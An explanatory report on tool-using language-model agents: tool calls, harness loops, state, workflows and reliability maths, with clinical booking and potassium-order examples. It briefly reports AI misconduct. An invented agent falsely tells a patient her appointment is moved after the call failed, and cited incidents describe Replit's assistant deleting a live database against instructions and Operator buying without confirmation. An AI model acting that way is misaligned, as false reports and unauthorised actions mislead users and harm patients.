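# How language-model agents choose tools and carry out multi-step tasks, and how reliable they are

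## Tool-using agents and what it means for them to be reliable

A language-model agent is a program that connects a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to software that can act on the model's output. A plain chatbot's reply goes to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent's output can go straight into another computer system and issue a refund or move a hospital appointment. Companies already use agents for programming, customer service and research, and some health-care firms use them to answer patients' phone calls.

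### What the model does and what the software does

A language model produces text by computing which word or fragment of a word (a token) is likely to come next, adding one, and repeating the computation on the longer text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, developers train such a model by running billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple computing units and adjusting the connections between the units when the output is wrong. They then train it further by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify. The facts a model can recite are a side effect of learning to predict text, according to *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

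A model answers using what training left in its connections and the text it has just received. The context window is the limit on that text. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and notes that the model's own response also takes up room in it. The company's flagship models can hold up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, but the window won't include a clinic's calendar for next Tuesday unless someone has put it there. Writing a sentence also doesn't change the calendar. A model can produce "I have moved your appointment to Tuesday" when the appointment hasn't moved, because the sentence is a plausible continuation of the conversation whether or not it is true.

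Developers get round this by giving the model tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a record search, a dose calculator or a booking system, that a developer has described to the model in text. To use one, the model writes a request in an agreed format that names the tool and supplies its arguments, the values the tool requires (such as a date or patient number). This request is called a tool call or function call. "The model never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). Other software reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the model's input. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Function calling*, uses the weather in Paris as its example. The model writes a call to a weather tool with "Paris" as the location, the developer's program looks up the temperature and sends back 25 degrees, and the model then writes its reply to the user.

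The software in the middle is called the harness, or "scaffolding" in the safety report and some other work. The whole system, rather than the model alone, is an agent if the harness runs the model in a loop, returning each result to the model so that it can call another tool or stop. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same distinction to choose which studies to include. It looked for features such as repeated steps, calls to outside tools or memory kept between steps, and excluded work that only put a medical question to a general-purpose model.

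The loop is also what makes multi-step reasoning possible, which here means choosing each step in the light of earlier results. Suppose a patient wants the earliest appointment with a dermatologist who accepts her insurance. Nobody can write out the right tool calls in advance. The agent has to look up her insurance plan, search for doctors who accept that plan, and check those doctors' calendars, and if the nearest one has nothing for two months it has to widen the search. A separate team, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, express this formally. At each step the model selects either a tool call or a final answer, conditional on the history so far: the request, the earlier calls and what came back from them. They write the running of a tool as

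Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s′*)

where *d* is the tool, *u* its arguments and *s* the condition of the outside world beforehand. Two things come out. The feedback *f* goes back to the model. The new condition of the world, *s′*, does not, except so far as the agent can observe it afterwards.

Requesting a tool, the tool running successfully, and the agent using the result correctly are separate events, and each can happen without the next. A model may write a good request but the booking server may time out, in which case the harness has to report the failure back (Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes an error flag for this). A tool may also run successfully on bad input. OpenAI offers a "strict mode" that makes calls conform to the tool's schema, the machine-readable description of its name, purpose and required arguments. This can guarantee that the date field contains a date, but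 not that it is the date the patient wanted. A tool may also return three free slots, all correct, and the model may then offer the patient a fourth that wasn't in the results. A log entry reading "call succeeded" is therefore evidence that the tool ran, but little evidence that the input was right or that the agent used the result correctly.

### An appointment, gone wrong four ways

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman with a cardiology follow-up on 9 June phones the clinic and reaches a language-model agent. She asks to move the visit to an afternoon the following week because she works mornings. The agent has tools to search for free slots and to book, reschedule and cancel appointments.

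The agent might call the wrong tool and book a new visit when it should have rescheduled the old one. The user gets an accurate confirmation for 16 June, but the visit on 9 June is still in the calendar, and she only finds out when she is billed for missing it.

An agent can also pick the right tool but fill in a wrong argument, such as the identifier of another doctor with the same surname. The booking system accepts the request because the slot exists and is free. When the patient arrives on the 16th, the receptionist eventually finds her on the other doctor's list in orthopaedics.

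An agent can also forget a constraint. After two searches for afternoon slots come back empty, it widens the search and chooses 9:15 in the morning. Every call was valid and the week is right, but the agent stopped applying a requirement she gave at the start of the conversation. This is probably the mildest of the four failures for her, because she can see the time in the confirmation message and ring back.

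Last, the rescheduling call times out, but the agent tells her that she is all set. The calendar hasn't changed, so she misses her visit on the 9th and has no appointment when she arrives a week later.

What strikes me as awkward for anyone trying to measure this is how alike

 most of these failures look at the moment the call ends. With the wrong tool, the wrong doctor or the false report, the patient hears the same polite confirmation that she would have heard after a correct booking. Only a look at the calendar itself would tell them apart.

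Companies are already using such agents in health care. Amazon's cloud division announced in November 2026 that its Connect Health agents can manage patients' incoming calls independently (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*). The division's director of health-care AI told a conference that, according to its customers, up to 60 percent of patient calls concern routine matters such as bookings and refills. Zocdoc, an online service for finding and booking doctors, has opened its bookings to agents acting for patients, which its chief executive called a "contrarian move" while much of the industry remains wary (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*). The software company Sierra credits an agent with doubling mammogram bookings. Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026)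 responds that completed screenings should be counted next. These are the companies' own statements, and they are mostly about volume, which doesn't measure whether the agents booked the right doctor.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all, while reliability is whether it does the task each time, despite ordinary disturbances, and causes only limited harm when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

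Their measure of consistency shows why an average success rate hides so much. Run the same task many times and let *p* be the share of runs that succeed. The task's consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², which equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Now imagine two booking agents that each succeed on 50 percent of requests. One always manages appointments with family doctors and never manages specialists, so it scores 1. The other is a coin toss on every request and scores 0. A clinic could put the first to use tomorrow by sending specialist requests to its staff, whereas it is hard to see what it could do with the second. (An agent that fails at everything also scores a perfect 1. The measure leaves capability out on purpose.)

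Robustness compares an agent's success under disturbance with its success in normal conditions. A disturbance may be a tool that times out, a changed date format or a patient who words the request differently. Predictability measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, so about 80 percent of the bookings it rates as 80 percent certain should turn out right. For safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the expected severity when it does, and subtract the product from 1. They keep this score out of their overall average because averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1 percent.

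Researchers who tested 15 models on two sets of tasks found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They also cite failures outside the laboratory. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

Results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, show the same gap in terms of task length. METR grades the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts success half the time. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, that was 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, noted at the time that the 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025), which is less than a fifth as long. Even an 80 percent success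 rate would be very poor for a clinic's telephone line, where it would mean one botched call in five. The chance that all of *k* runs succeed, which researchers write as pass^*k*, is lower still.

A 50 percent success rate can be an average over some tasks the agent always completes and others it always fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single test run is most misleading for tasks with mixed results, because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time.

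### Why writing to a medical record raises the stakes

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which clinicians read a patient's chart and place orders. It holds data such as medications, allergies and test results. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR, pronounced "fire") is a standard that gives this data a common format and programs a common way to read and write it. An agent using FHIR could look up a patient's potassium level with one tool call and order a supplement with another.

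Ordering the supplement is a write action, which changes something outside the agent, while the lookup only reads. A clinician who gets a wrong answer from an agent has a chance to doubt it before anything happens. But if the agent enters a wrong dose in the chart or removes an allergy, the next nurse or pharmacist has little reason to question the change, and the agent may later read it back as fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that agents pose heightened risks because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

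Whether an action reads or writes is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Some mistaken write actions, such as a booking, take a minute to undo, but a dose that a patient has swallowed can't be undone. Bad answers also do damage. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Still, caution about write actions partly explains why clinical practice has adopted agents more slowly than many other fields, as Xu and colleagues found in their health-care survey, and why most of the research still takes place in benchmarks and controlled settings.

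### How capable agents are in late 2026

Figures in this field go out of date within months, and GPT-5's already are. At the start of 2026, the longest 50 percent horizon that METR had measured on software tasks was about five hours. By March it was about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had too few very long tasks to make a precise estimate.

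METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The safety report, whose evidence stops before December 2025, had listed independent multi-day projects among the things AI could not do. Moving a cardiology appointment is trivial by comparison, so an agent that fails at it in late 2026 is much more likely to lack reliability than capability.

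Progress has been slower on work that no program can check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, including the two that lead the group's capability index. None met Epoch's standard for its employees.

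## How the software lets a model choose tools, keep track of a conversation and order its steps

Agents that do very different jobs, such as completing a week's worth of programming or rescheduling a cardiology appointment, run on much the same loop of tool calls and results. Agents differ mainly in what the harness puts into the model's input and in how much the model controls the order of the steps.

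### One request, step by step

Suppose a hospital doctor asks an agent to check the latest potassium level of patient P-1047 and to request a replacement order if it is low. (The patient, the tools and all the clinical values here are illustrative and no guide to treatment.) The hospital's programmers have given the agent two tools. One reads laboratory results, and the other files a draft order for a doctor to sign. The schema of the first might look like this in the format that OpenAI uses, which is JSON, a plain-text way of setting down named fields and their values:

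```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_latest_lab",
  "description": "Return a patient's latest result for one laboratory test.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "patient_id": {"type": "string"},
      "test": {"type": "string", "enum": ["potassium", "sodium", "creatinine"]}
    },
    "required": ["patient_id", "test"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
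  "strict": true
}
```

The description is ordinary prose for the model to read. The list after "enum" gives the only permitted tests, and the lines below it require both arguments and forbid any others.

The harness puts this schema and that of the order tool, `request_potassium_order`, into the model's input, together with the hospital's standing instructions and the doctor's request. In the instructions, the hospital defines low as below 3.5 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and sets the replacement at 40 mmol by mouth. The model writes a tool call:

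```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "name": "get_latest_lab",
  "arguments": "{\"patient_id\":\"P-1047\",\"test\":\"potassium\"}"
}
```

Nothing has happened in the hospital's systems yet. The harness now reads the name and the arguments, queries the laboratory database and wraps the record it finds in a result:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_01",
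  "output": "{\"test\":\"potassium\",\"value\":3.1,\"unit\":\"mmol/L\",\"collected\":\"2026-12-04T06:10\",\"status\":\"final\"}"
}
```

The `call_id` ties the result to the request, which keeps results apart when the model has asked for several things at once.

A model keeps no record of its own between one call and the next, so its input has to include the whole history again, and that input gets longer each time:

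| Step | What the model's input contains | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, both schemas, the doctor's request | A call to `get_latest_lab` |
| 2 | All of that, plus the first call and its result, 3.1 mmol/L | A call to `request_potassium_order` for 40 mmol by mouth |
| 3 | All of that, plus the second call and its result, "order 88, awaiting signature" | A report to the doctor, with no tool call |

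The model decides to place the order at step 2. Its input contains both the result and the threshold, and it continues the text with an order. The harness has no code that compares 3.1 with 3.5. If the potassium had been 4.2, the software would have run in the same way, but the model should have written at that step that the patient needed no replacement.

The harness stops at step 3 because there is no tool call. Anthropic describes this as a "while" loop, in which the harness runs the tool and continues as long as the model has stopped to use one. This rule depends only on the form of the output, so the loop would also have ended if the model had written "potassium replaced" while the order was still waiting for a signature.

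### What determines which tool the model names

The model itself picks the tool, without a separate selection component. It generates the name `get_latest_lab` token by token, like the rest of its output, so the choice depends on its input text and its training.

The schemas are part of that text. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the block of standing instructions, in a syntax it has trained the model to use. A vague description can therefore cause a wrong choice, just as a vague request can. OpenAI recommends an "intern test", which means checking whether a person could use the function correctly with only the information the model gets. An intern with the schema above would probably ask whether "latest" includes preliminary results, so the description should include the answer.

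Training for tool calls goes back to systems such as Toolformer, which researchers at Meta presented in 2023. They had a model insert possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. They ran the calls, kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the text with those calls in it. In their survey of tool use, Xu and colleagues place Toolformer among the early systems that taught models to recognise a single need and format a request for it correctly.

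Developers now train models on complete task runs. Anthropic publishes schemas for some common tools, such as a command line, a file editor and a browser, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used those exact schemas. According to the company, Claude calls these tools more reliably and recovers better from errors than it would with a custom tool for the same job. This advantage does not extend to a tool that a hospital builds for its own orders.

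Developers can rule out badly formed calls with constrained decoding. For each new token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software removes those that would break the schema before picking from the rest. Once the model has begun to fill in the `test` field, for example, only the three permitted names can follow. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains that this guarantees that the arguments match the schema, which prevents the malformed JSON, missing fields and wrong data types listed in Anthropic's *Structured outputs*.

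The model can still enter a wrong value, such as `P-1074` instead of `P-1047`, because both are valid strings. A strict schema can even force a wrong value. If the doctor asks about magnesium and the model has already begun a call to this tool, the filter allows only three tests, none of which is magnesium. Strict mode also requires every field, so a model that lacks a piece of information has to write something there unless the developer has allowed an empty value.

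*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for tool-using agents, scores the form of a tool call separately from the choice of tool. A program checks that the tool exists, that the arguments match the schema and that the call runs without an error. A model judges whether the tool was a sensible one to call.

OpenAI also advises developers to use ordinary code instead of the model where they can, and for the worst errors this helps more than any schema. For example, if the doctor has already opened the patient's chart, the application has the patient's identifier. The developer can leave `patient_id` out of the schema and have the code fill it in, so the model can't name the wrong patient.

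By default the model may call no tool, one tool or several. OpenAI's settings can also require at least one call, force a particular function or restrict the model to a subset of the tools. Forcing the lookup at step 1 of the trace makes sense because it stops the model from relying on a potassium value mentioned earlier in the conversation, but forcing the order tool would produce an order whatever the potassium was.

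Making several tool calls in one step saves time if none of them needs another's result. The agent could fetch potassium and creatinine (a measure of kidney function, which bears on whether replacement is safe) together, but it needs both results before ordering replacement. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the Claude Agent SDK, the company's library for building agents, can run read-only tools at the same time but runs tools that change something one after another. Custom tools also run one after another unless the developer has marked them as read-only.

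### Large catalogues, shared protocols and generated code

A hospital might have hundreds of tools, and every schema takes up room in the context window. Definitions from a typical set of five services, including GitHub and Slack, can use about 55,000 tokens before the model does any work, according to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*. Claude also gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this "just a soft suggestion".

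Both companies have responded by making search a tool. The harness marks most schemas as deferred, which keeps them out of the model's input. In Anthropic's version, the model writes a query, and the search compares it with the names and descriptions of the tools and their arguments, returning up to five matches by default. The platform then inserts the full schemas of those tools into the conversation, and the model calls one of them. Anthropic says this typically saves over 85 percent of the tokens. It accepts up to 10,000 deferred tools in a request.

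Search can miss a tool that the model would have seen on a full list. Suppose the hospital's tool is named `chem_panel`, and its description mentions electrolytes but not potassium. A search for "potassium" then returns an empty list rather than an error, and the model may conclude that the hospital has no such tool. OpenAI's *Tool search* acknowledges that the extra step and the dependence on finding the relevant tool are drawbacks of deferring.

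OpenAI partly addresses this by grouping tools into namespaces such as "laboratory" or "billing" and giving the model each namespace's name and description from the start. Anthropic advises developers to keep the three to five most-used tools loaded at all times. It recommends doing without tool search when there are fewer than ten tools.

Many of the tools in such catalogues reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format that Anthropic introduced in 2024. For example, a company that makes laboratory software can set up an MCP server, a program that offers the company's tools in this format. Any agent that supports the protocol can then fetch the list of tools and call them, so the company doesn't have to write a separate connector for each agent. By July 2026, the main MCP libraries were getting almost half a billion downloads a month, according to that month's release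 announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The July version removed sessions from the protocol. Each request now carries everything the server needs to process it, so any copy of the server can answer. If a server needs to connect one call with the next, one of its tools can return a handle, such as the number of a draft order, which the model passes back as an argument. The protocol's maintainers found that this works better than session state hidden from the model, because the model can carry a visible handle from one tool to another. However, the model can copy the handle wrongly. A tool that needs confirmation halfway through returns a request for input, and the agent's software repeats the original call with the answer attached.

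A model can write a short program that makes the calls, instead of writing them one at a time. OpenAI supports this in JavaScript. Suppose the doctor asks about all 40 patients on a ward. The ordinary loop would add 40 laboratory records to the history, and the model would have to compare each one with the threshold. A program can fetch the 40 results and return only the patients whose result is below 3.5. This keeps the history much shorter, and code compares numbers without mistakes. But if the program reads the wrong field, the error affects all 40 patients.

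### Keeping track of the conversation

The potassium trace replays its full history at every step. This is the simplest way to carry a conversation from one step to the next, and it loses nothing. OpenAI's *Running agents* lists four ways to store the history. The application can hold it directly or use a session store that the developer controls. OpenAI's servers can also keep it, either as a named conversation or as a chain in which each request points to the previous response. With either of these server-side methods, the developer sends only what is new. OpenAI recommends choosing one method per conversation, because mixing them can duplicate material. If the doctor's request appeared twice in the input, the model might treat it as two requests.

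Providers reduce the computation needed for replay by caching earlier work, which they can reuse as long as the beginning of the input stays the same. To keep the earlier text unchanged and the cache valid, OpenAI adds newly found tools at the end of the model's input, and MCP servers now return their lists of tools in a fixed order.

Even with caching, the history eventually fills the context window. The crudest remedy is truncation, which drops the oldest messages, but these usually include the request. For the woman who worked mornings, the need for an afternoon appointment would have been among the first details dropped.

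A gentler method is to summarise older messages and keep the most recent ones, which the Claude Agent SDK does automatically when the context window is nearly full. This is called compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, so it advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the SDK adds to every request. The file can also list what a summary must preserve. Anthropic notes that if compaction removes the messages in which the agent found tools by searching, the agent has to search for them again. The agent in MCP-Bench summarises each tool result as it arrives, because some tools return very long outputs.

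A summary of the potassium case might read "potassium low, replacement requested". This is accurate but omits the potassium value, the time of the blood sample and the order number. An agent that later has to check whether the doctor signed will need the order number. Xu and colleagues reviewed many such memory systems and conclude that the main design problem is how to retain what matters for later decisions, rather than whether to store more.

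Information can also stay outside the window, in files or a database, until the agent fetches it. Xu and colleagues cite Reflexion, which stores lessons in words from earlier failures, and Memento, which retrieves successful past trajectories. In LangGraph, an orchestration framework from the company LangChain, checkpointers save the state of a single conversation, and stores hold facts and preferences for use in any conversation. A checkpoint would hold the pending order, and a store would hold a doctor's standing preference for tablets over a drip.

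With a checkpoint, a LangGraph agent can also resume after a crash, but the developer has to choose a checkpointer that writes to a database, because the simplest one keeps everything in memory and loses it when the program restarts. Saved state also lets an agent wait for approval. OpenAI treats an approval as a pause in a run, not a new turn, so if the doctor takes an hour to approve an action, the agent continues from where it stopped. The Claude Agent SDK can also fork a session, continuing from a copy of the history and leaving the original unchanged.

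Forking copies only the conversation, though, so both copies act on the same hospital record. If each requests potassium, the patient ends up with two orders. Saving more history doesn't prevent this, because the model chooses based on its history while the tool acts on the actual state of the outside world, the *s* in the notation of Xu and colleagues. In the trace, the history contains a potassium of 3.1 from ten past six in the morning. If the agent resumes at eleven, the laboratory may have reported a new value of 4.0 and a nurse may have given a dose, but neither will be in the model's history unless it checks again.

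A lost reply can also leave the history out of step with the database, even without a delay. Suppose the hospital's system files order 88, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the harness. The history now records a failure, although the database holds the order. The model may reasonably try again, which would create a second order. To avoid this, either the agent has to read the record again before it writes, or the ordering system has to recognise a repeated request.

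### Who decides what comes next

In the trace, the model looks something up, considers the result and then acts on it. Shunyu Yao and colleagues popularised this pattern in 2022 under the name ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting". They prompted a model to write a short thought, then an action, and to read the result before writing the next thought. Developers now train models to call tools, so few builders need ReAct's original prompts, but the loop is recognisably the same.

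Its weakness, according to Xu and colleagues, is that it runs steps one at a time. Steps that could run together wait for one another, and early mistakes accumulate through the rest of the run. An agent can instead write out all the steps before running any, which lets a person or a program inspect the whole plan. For the potassium request, the plan would be to look up the value, compare it, and order if it is low. But if the laboratory returns a note asking for a new sample instead of a number, the plan has no step for handling it.

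Several research systems mix planning with improvisation. ADaPT starts work directly and breaks a task into parts only when a step fails. In HIPLAN, a planner sets milestones and a separate executor works to reach them. ARTIS tries out risky actions in an internal simulator before committing to them.

A programmer can also set the order of steps in advance. LangChain distinguishes workflows, whose paths are fixed in code, from agents, which define their own processes and tool use. LangGraph supports both and represents a workflow as a graph, in which the nodes are steps and the connections show which step may follow which. In a potassium workflow, the first node would fetch the result and the second would compare it with 3.5 in ordinary code. The workflow would then either draft an order or produce a message that the patient needs nothing. An advantage of this design is that the task hardly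 needs a language model.

A model is more useful at a branch that code can't easily decide. In what LangChain calls routing, a model reads each incoming message and sends it down the right path, such as refills, test results or appointments. A workflow can also loop, with one model call drafting a text and another evaluating it, until the draft is acceptable.

When nobody knows the subtasks in advance, an orchestrator, usually a model itself, divides up the work, hands the parts to workers and combines their results. If the doctor wants all 40 patients reviewed before the morning round, the orchestrator might start one worker per patient. In the Claude Agent SDK, a worker (a "subagent") starts with a fresh conversation and returns only its final response, so the 40 charts don't fill the orchestrator's context window.

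Because of this separation, the worker doesn't receive the earlier conversation, and it has no record that the doctor wanted to leave out patients on dialysis unless the orchestrator passes that on. The orchestrator receives the worker's conclusion without the steps behind it. OpenAI's Agents SDK also offers a handoff, in which a specialist agent takes over the run.

Any of these arrangements can go on too long. By default, the Claude Agent SDK sets no limit on turns or spending, and the loop runs until the model writes a response without a tool call. Anthropic calls a budget "a good default for production agents". A run that reaches its limit ends with an error and no final answer, and OpenAI also treats an exceeded turn limit as a failure. The MCP-Bench agent instead stops after at most 20 rounds and writes an answer from whatever it has collected.

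That is reasonable for a literature search. For medical orders an error is safer, because an answer based on unfinished work may look the same as a complete one. Even with an error, if the run hits its limit after placing an order but before reporting it, the order is in the system and the doctor hasn't been told.

### Flexibility and predictability

By late 2026 the main toolkits overlap a good deal. OpenAI's comparison of its own products lists three levels of control. The Agents API runs the loop for the developer and saves the agent's progress, the Agents SDK runs the loop inside the developer's own application, and the Responses API lets the developer build the loop from scratch. The table compares the Agents SDK with its two counterparts.

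| | LangGraph | OpenAI Agents SDK | Claude Agent SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Fixed graph, free loop or a mixture | Free loop, with handoffs to specialist agents | Free loop, with subagents |
| Saved state | Checkpoints for one conversation, stores across conversations | History in the application, in a session store or on OpenAI's servers | Sessions that a developer can resume or fork |
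| Human approval | Pause, then continue from a checkpoint | Pause, then continue the same run | Permission rules or a request for approval before a tool runs |

The choice between these products probably matters less than how much freedom the developer leaves to the model. A free loop can handle unforeseen situations. If the laboratory asks for a new sample, the agent can look for a tool that orders one, and if the harness blocks a call, the model is told so in the result and typically tries another approach. But two runs of the same request may take different routes, so a successful run tests only one of them.

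In a fixed workflow, the programmer can list every path and test each one. Code can prevent the model from placing an order before the lookup, whereas a model in a free loop is only very likely to do the lookup first. What the model writes at each step can still vary. If a routing step mistakes a question about a test result for a refill request, the workflow then predictably follows the wrong path. Cases the programmer didn't think of have no path and need a person to handle them.

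LangChain recommends agents where problems and solutions are unpredictable, so the potassium request, which is predictable, belongs in a workflow. The search for a dermatologist who takes a patient's insurance is better suited to a free loop, because each step depends on what the last one found. Many clinical requests combine the two. "Find out why her potassium keeps falling, and replace it if you need to" requires an open-ended search through the chart, followed by an order that should go through the same steps every time. A developer can use a free loop for the search and a fixed path for the order. The fixed path can fetch the potassium again and check it against the threshold before filing the order, but it can't check whether the agent was right about why the potassium was falling.

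## What probability theory says about long chains of steps

An open-ended search through a patient's chart may take dozens of steps, and every step is a chance to go wrong. Suppose that finding out why a patient's potassium keeps falling takes 27 steps, that the agent has to get all of them right, and that each succeeds with probability *p* whatever happens in the others. Independent probabilities multiply, so the chance that a task of *n* steps succeeds is

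*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^*n*

If steps succeed or fail independently, an agent with a probability *p* = 0.99 of getting each step right completes a task of *n* = 27 steps about 76 percent of the time. With *p* = 0.95, the figure is about 25 percent.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 27 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 25% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 76% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 97% | 90% |

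A clinic that wants 95 percent of its 27-step tasks to succeed needs each step to succeed about 99.8 percent of the time.

### Catching errors

That calculation treats every error as fatal, which is too harsh. An agent sees the result of each call, and one that has typed the wrong patient number may notice the wrong name on the record and try again. Let *r* be the share of errors that the agent, or the software around it, catches and repairs before they do damage. A step now ends well if it was right, or if it was wrong and something repaired it:

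*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

If *p* is 0.95 and *r* is 0.8, this gives 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, and the chance of completing the 27-step task is again 76 percent.

The share of steps that stay wrong is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), the error rate times the share of errors missed. Dividing either factor by five has the same effect on the outcome, so catching errors can matter as much as avoiding them. Catching them may also be much easier. Cutting a model's mistakes to a fifth can mean waiting for a better model, whereas checking that the name on the chart matches the name in the request takes a few lines of code.

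Checks can also do harm. Suppose the same check catches 80 percent of errors but also spoils 1 percent of the steps that were right. The weaker agent's chance of completing 27 steps without an error still rises from 25 to 59 percent. But for an agent that was already right 99 percent of the time, that chance drops from 76 to 72 percent, because the agent makes so few errors that the check spoils more steps than it fixes. For errors that are discovered only after an irreversible action, *r* is zero.

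When a second agent checks the first, both may be wrong more often than multiplying their error rates suggests. If each errs on 5 percent of steps, multiplying gives 0.25 percent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against this calculation, citing experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A checker that misses the same things as the first agent will have a low *r* on the first agent's errors.

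### At least once, or every time

So far *n* has counted the steps in one run, but a clinic also needs consistent results when the same request comes in many times. An existing measure for repeated runs of programming tasks, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits code generation, where a test can pick out the attempt that works. A patient on the telephone gets only one attempt, and the next patient with the same request should get the same result. To measure this consistency, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on serving simulated customers of a shop and an airline, proposed pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, averaged over tasks.

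Both have simple estimators. Run each task *n* times, count its successes *c*, and write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to pick *b* things out of *a*. Then

pass^*k* = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@*k* = 1 − average over tasks of C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain nothing but successes. Take a task that an agent completes in 5 of 8 runs. There are 56 ways to pick three of the runs, and 10 of them contain three successes, so pass^3 is 18 percent. Only one contains three failures, so pass@3 is 98 percent. (Cubing 5/8 instead would give 24 percent. With few runs per task, that shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.)

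Cubing the average success rate over a whole set of tasks can also give the wrong pass^3. If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on half of its tasks and 10 percent of the time on the other half, its average is 50 percent, and 0.5³ is 12.5 percent. But pass^3 is the average of 0.9³ (72.9 percent) and 0.1³ (0.1 percent), which is 36.5 percent. When tasks differ in difficulty, pass^*k* is always higher than the *k*th power of the average, because the agent is much more likely to succeed on all *k* attempts at an easy task than at a task of average difficulty.

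Real agents show the same pattern. Yao and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks in a single run. If every task had been equally hard, the chance of completing a task in all of eight runs (pass^8) would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2 percent. They measured about 25 percent, which is still poor for a shop but is higher than 2 percent because the failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

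The gap between pass^*k* and the power of the average therefore helps to separate random from systematic failures. A random failure is bad luck in one run, and retrying will often fix it. A systematic failure recurs whenever the agent attempts the same task, perhaps because a tool's description is misleading. Retries do little for it, so someone has to find the cause. In the example with half the tasks at 90 percent, pass@3 is 63.5 percent, whereas an agent with a 50 percent chance on every task would reach 87.5 percent.

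METR's runs suggest that many failures are systematic. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that every run had the same outcome in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60 percent expected under independence. A later section applies pass^3 to clinical tasks.

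### Whether steps fail independently

The formula *p*^*n* assumes that a step is equally likely to succeed early or late, and in a short task or a long one. This describes averages fairly well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks of increasing length in 10,664 runs and compared three shapes of decline. The geometric curve (*p*^*n*) fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The rest had a threshold or a cliff, with strong models staying near-perfect up to a critical length. A cliff is more worrying for anyone who tests an agent on short tasks and then uses it on long ones, because the short tests would not reveal the drop. The rate of decline depended on the kind of task almost as much as on the model.

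A good fit doesn't show that the steps are independent, and more direct tests suggest they aren't. Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, a starting number and two lists, and asked it to multiply by an entry from one list, add an entry from the other, and repeat. Each problem had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. In the first experiment, the additional steps made the model less accurate on the first 24, which it got right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

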